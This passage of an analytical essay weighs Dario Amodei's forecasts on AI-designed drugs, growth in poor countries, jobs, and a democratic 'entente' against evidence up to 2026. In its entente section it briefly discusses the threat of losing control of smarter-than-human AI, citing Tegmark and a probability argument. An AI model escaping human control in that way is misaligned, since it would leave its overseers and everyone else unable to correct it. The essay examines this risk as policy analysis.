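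Amodei thereby concedes much of Teslo's argument. If approval still takes 7 to 8 years, a drug that AI designs in the first year after powerful AI arrives will reach patients in the eighth or ninth year. That leaves no time for the "few tries" that Amodei thinks each problem needs. His 2024 timetable therefore depends on governments changing the rules, which he had earlier considered helpful but less important. He still thinks weak drugs are the main cause, since he attributes part of the delay to regulators' assumption that most candidates will fail.

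Amodei and Teslo both want better surrogate endpoints, but Teslo shows that these can take a long time to establish. Researchers took 12 years to get bone density accepted as one for osteoporosis trials, even though the science was sound, because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. The two differ more on early human trials. Teslo wants many more of them, run faster, because AI needs human data to predict what a drug will do in people. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves, and industry leaders told Teslo that this is about twice as fast as the American system. Amodei puts more weight on replacing tests with AI predictions, but those predictions would need the same human data.

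Regulators had started on parts of his list before he published it. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials. A month later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced plans to phase out its requirement for animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, partly by using AI models of toxicity. These steps could shorten the work before and around a trial, but not the wait to see whether patients live longer.

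### AI-designed drugs and treatments so far

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by autumn 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three candidates had reached the last stages:

| Drug | Condition | Role of AI | Stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, 320 patients | Results around October 2029 |
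| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two phase 3 trials, 786 patients each | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is closest to approval, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March. Calling it an AI drug overstates AI's role. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 using physics simulations as well as machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* reports that Takeda bought it at the end of 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared.

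Zasocitinib is still a useful test of Amodei's claim about trials, because it works very well. About 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. It also beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Taylor, 2026, *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*). The gap over placebo is an effect size of about 1.2, so the sample-size rule gives only a dozen patients per arm. Yet one of the main trials enrolled 1,108 people (RTTNews, *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*). Takeda had to compare the drug with an existing treatment as well as a placebo, and to look for side effects. It will have taken about seven years to get from identifying the drug to the FDA's decision, even though the effect is large and doctors can see it on the skin within months.

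Rentosertib is a better example of what AI can do in the laboratory. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it typically finds a candidate ready for pre-trial safety work in 12 to 18 months, instead of the usual two and a half to four years. In a 12-week trial of rentosertib in 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air on average than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. That is encouraging, but the trial split its patients among four groups and mainly tested safety. AI may have saved one to three years in the laboratory, but the phase 3 trial's main results are due three years after the first dose, even though it treats each patient for only a year.

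AI-designed drugs do better than others in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that this advantage may not last into later trials. One candidate from Verge Genomics, for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

None of the three leading drugs depended on the language models of 2025 and 2026. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, on Springer Nature Communities, records that Insilico had published rentosertib's path from target to first human trials by March 2024, before Amodei's essay appeared. A Moderna cancer vaccine that AI enthusiasts celebrated in 2026 did not depend on those models either. Its developers used machine learning, but human trials began in September 2022, according to Transformer. A drug that today's models designed from scratch would probably still be in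 the laboratory, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence of what those models can do.

Automated laboratories are at an earlier stage. Insilico and its partners used an AI-driven laboratory to test the mechanism that rentosertib targets in ageing cells. Jacob Kimmel, head of the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots handle some simple tasks but still struggle with most biological research, which involves constant small decisions and delicate handwork. Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, a set of tools for researchers, in October 2025, but it has not produced an approved treatment. Amodei conceded in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises".

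The most direct evidence in mental health comes from behavioural therapy. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half on average among the depressed users, with an effect size above 0.8 compared with the control group. The trial was fast, as Amodei would expect for a treatment with a large effect. But the control group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from getting any attention. The researchers followed people for eight weeks, which is too short to show that the chatbot cured anyone's depression.

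## Whether the gains would reach poor countries, workers and democracies

Amodei wrote in 2024 that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. He guessed that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

### Health and growth in poor countries

Amodei's best argument is that some advances make delivery easier. Health workers have to treat malaria every time someone catches it, but would need to give a one-dose vaccine only once. Scientists might also wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. That would take a few releases instead of a campaign to treat millions of people. He also expects AI to plan health campaigns and supply routes better than people do.

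He cites polio as a disease that health campaigns have nearly eradicated, but the effort is far behind schedule. Doctors have had a vaccine since 1955, and in 1988 governments set out to eradicate the disease by 2000. The virus was still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2025, largely because of conflict and distrust of vaccinators, which better planning can only partly overcome.

New drugs can also take years to reach poor countries. Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, but PEPFAR, the American programme that later paid for them across much of Africa, started only in 2003. Under Amodei's guess, if approval takes as long as it does now, poor countries would have only about two years of the window left to catch up once the first drugs designed by powerful AI were approved. His guess is more plausible for improvements that need no approval,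 such as better-run vaccination campaigns.

In January 2026 Amodei praised PEPFAR and the Gates Foundation for saving tens of millions of lives. But the US government had closed USAID, which ran much of PEPFAR, in 2025. A lack of intelligence did not cause the closure, so more capable AI would not obviously reverse it. Private money could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though Amodei did not say in his January essay which causes would receive it.

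Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI advice, and half from the spread of technology that AI helped develop. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to China's current level in 5 to 10 years.

The sum only just works. Income growing by 20% a year is multiplied by 1.2 to the power *t* after *t* years, so $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income is about $13,000 a head, which Africa would therefore reach shortly after the window closed. Amodei's 20% is also growth of the whole economy, and Africa's population is growing by about 2.5% a year. Allowing for that, income per head would grow by only about 17% a year:

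| Growth of the whole economy | Income per head after 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly the recent rate) | $2,150 | $2,300 | 129 |
| 10% (East Asia's best decades) | $2,850 | $4,050 | 27 |
| 20% (the dream scenario) | $4,400 | $9,700 | 12 |

Amodei adds that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above today's American income of about $75,000 per person. Even with no population growth, a country would need to start at about $12,000 to reach that level in ten years. India, at under $3,000, would end up below $19,000.

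Amodei cites as precedent the 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. But that growth already came partly from absorbing foreign technology, so the second 10% he expects from the spread of technology partly counts the same gains twice. Those countries also relied on cheap labour to export factory goods, and Amodei acknowledges that automation could make development harder for countries yet to industrialise. He hopes useful technology will spread through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. That is plausible for a cheap AI service on a phone, but about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home.

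By 2026 Amodei also worried that growth might concentrate in Silicon Valley and leave the rest of the world behind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, partly by aligning their rules for approving drugs. Neither essay replaces the 20% figure with a forecast of what poor countries should expect by default.

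### Jobs

In 2024 Amodei expected comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while. People can still have useful work when a machine is better at everything, as long as machine time is scarce. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or handle 10 customer calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or handle one call. The AI gives up ten reports for each call it handles and the person gives up only one, so it makes sense for the person to take the calls.

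The argument implies that people will have work, but not that it will pay a living wage. If an AI costs $5 an hour and handles ten calls in that time, each call costs 50 cents. An employer would then pay a person who takes an hour per call no more than 50 cents an hour. As AI gets cheaper, that maximum wage falls too. Amodei recognised in 2024 that this protection for workers would end once AI was cheap and good enough at everything, but he thought the human economy might last "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. He suggested that a universal basic income might then be a small part of the solution.

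His public statements since then have varied in tone:

| Date | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Comparative advantage is "very powerful", but AI will eventually take over the remaining human tasks |
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years |
| January 2026 | He would bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market adjusting as it has before |
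| May 2026 | If AI does 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10% |
| June 2026 | There is a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss |

The March statement comes from CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei's May 2026 argument was almost the same as one he had made in October 2024, though *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as changing the narrative. He has consistently expected AI to make workers more productive before it replaces them, but he has changed his estimate of how long the productive stage will last.

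In January Amodei gave several reasons to think this period would be short. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It also affects many kinds of mental work at once, so a junior analyst who loses a job in finance cannot simply move to law or consulting. New jobs may not help much, because AI could do those too. And when users find a gap in what AI can do, developers collect examples and train the next model to fill it. That undermines the 90% argument, which assumes that people will keep doing the last 10% of the work.

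The optimistic case relies on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo argues that cheaper services will likewise create more demand for workers. Whether they do depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If AI makes lawyers *k* times as productive and prices fall in proportion, the number of lawyers needed changes by a factor of

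$$k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

where *ε* is the percentage rise in demand for each 1% fall in price. With a tenfold gain in productivity, an *ε* of 1.5 would mean about three times as many lawyers, but an *ε* of 0.5 would mean about a third as many. The paradox is therefore a possibility that economists have to check in each industry. It also takes time, and Amodei warned at the same event that AI's speed could cause "big disruption" before the economy adjusted.

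So far the evidence favours the optimists. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June, with roughly one job opening for every unemployed person. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude than among workers in less exposed jobs. He thinks this is because AI's abilities are so uneven. Every occupation on the Labor Department's list included at least one task that Claude could not handle.

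McCrory's comparison may miss the people Amodei worries about most. Official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never found a first job does not count in either group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employers may have been hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, which would fit both findings. But interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology also affected those jobs, and a 13% relative decline for one age group is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level work.

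McCrory and Amodei disagree less than Lichtenberg's headline suggests. Amodei wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and his five-year forecast runs until May 2030. McCrory looked only one year ahead and expected AI to have no noticeable effect on unemployment by mid-2027. If McCrory is right, unemployment would have to more than double in the three years after that for Amodei's forecast to come true. American unemployment rose that quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, but new technology has never caused such a rise.

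In its economic framework of June 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, recommends policies for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and an unprecedented level. In the mildest case, the government would pay for training and insure workers against the loss of pay from taking a lower-paid job. In the worst, new taxes would fund an income for much of the population. Anthropic also committed $200 million to research on such policies and $150 million to fellowships in American communities. In September it published scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on these scenarios, and the figure in its headline is a possible outcome, not a forecast.

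By early December, Amodei had said that the risk to jobs might limit how fast companies introduce AI in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). Slower adoption would give workers more time to adjust but delay some of the growth he hopes for.

### The entente strategy

AI could strengthen autocrats' propaganda and surveillance, so Amodei wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives. Under his entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal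 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

He thinks AI might then also help democracy within countries, by helping people get round censorship and giving dissidents expert advice on organising. But that depends on dictators being unable to block it, and he concedes that victory is far from assured.

The strategy also conflicts with his hopes for poor countries. He calls bringing AI's benefits to everyone a moral imperative, yet the coalition would offer those benefits in exchange for political support. Sick people in a country whose dictator refused to join might have to wait for treatment. Amodei could avoid this conflict by proposing to share medicine unconditionally and bargain only with chips and military aid, but he does not make that distinction.

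Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked the strategy within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark 2024). He argues that the contest would be a "suicide race" because, if nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He also argues that a Western race would push China to race, and that both would take less care over safety. Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and ban anything more powerful until its makers can show that it is safe. He expects China to adopt such rules out of self-interest.

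Much of this disagreement is about two probabilities. Suppose that losing control of AI would be as bad as a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, and that democracies would win a race if they entered one. Let *p* be the chance that they then lose control of the AI they build, and *q* the chance that an authoritarian rival builds it if they hold back. Racing is the better choice only if *p* is smaller than *q*. Tegmark thinks *p* is very high and that *q* could be low. Amodei argued in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would continue developing AI because nobody could enforce an agreement to stop, which puts *q* close to 1.

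His best reply to Tegmark is that a lead can reduce *p*, because democracies that are well ahead can slow down and make their systems safer before anyone catches up. He hopes to create that lead by restricting chip sales. In his 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls about fourfold each year. A rival with a sixteenth of the computing power would get there about two years later, assuming it became more efficient at the same rate. That is as long as the "extra year or two" he asked for in September when he called for slower progress. But the lead helps only if companies use it to slow down, and competition between American companies gives each a reason to keep going fast.

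Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's position on agreements with China. In early December, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) reported that he thought the American industry should consider a worldwide pause if the parties could verify compliance. He still opposed the United States pausing alone. His position is consistent with his earlier argument because verification would lower *q*, although in January he had seen no way to verify compliance.

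### Cooperation with the American government

The strategy also assumes that AI companies and democratic governments will work closely together, but the American government has not always done what Amodei wanted on chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, and the US government would take a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that selling such technology to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. By June he was supporting two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

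Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a more direct test. They had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but could not agree on how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

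Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

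This dispute is strong evidence against assuming close cooperation. Amodei had written in January that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he called domestic mass surveillance a "bright red line". When Anthropic insisted on such limits, the government treated the company as a security threat. But the Pentagon's concern has some basis. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power, and a military that relies on a private company's model has reason to worry that the company might change it.

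The two sides could still cooperate on safety. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruling, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Those commitments concern how companies manage their own risks and leave open who decides how the military may use AI, the issue in the Pentagon dispute.

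In his June essay, Amodei keeps the coalition but asks much more of its members, who would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression, including at home. He proposes that the United States ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and make those used elsewhere answerable to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying people's data in bulk for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to advice from an AI as capable as the one the government was using.

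He wants limits on companies too. Governments could block dangerous models after independent testing, and companies would need more internal checks than ordinary businesses have. One such check at Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

These additions address a weakness in the 2024 plan, which focused much more on keeping AI from autocracies than on stopping democracies from abusing it. But under the June essay's proposal, each coalition member keeps full authority over its own affairs. The coalition could refuse chips to a small country that broke the rules, but would have little power over the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips and build many of the leading models.
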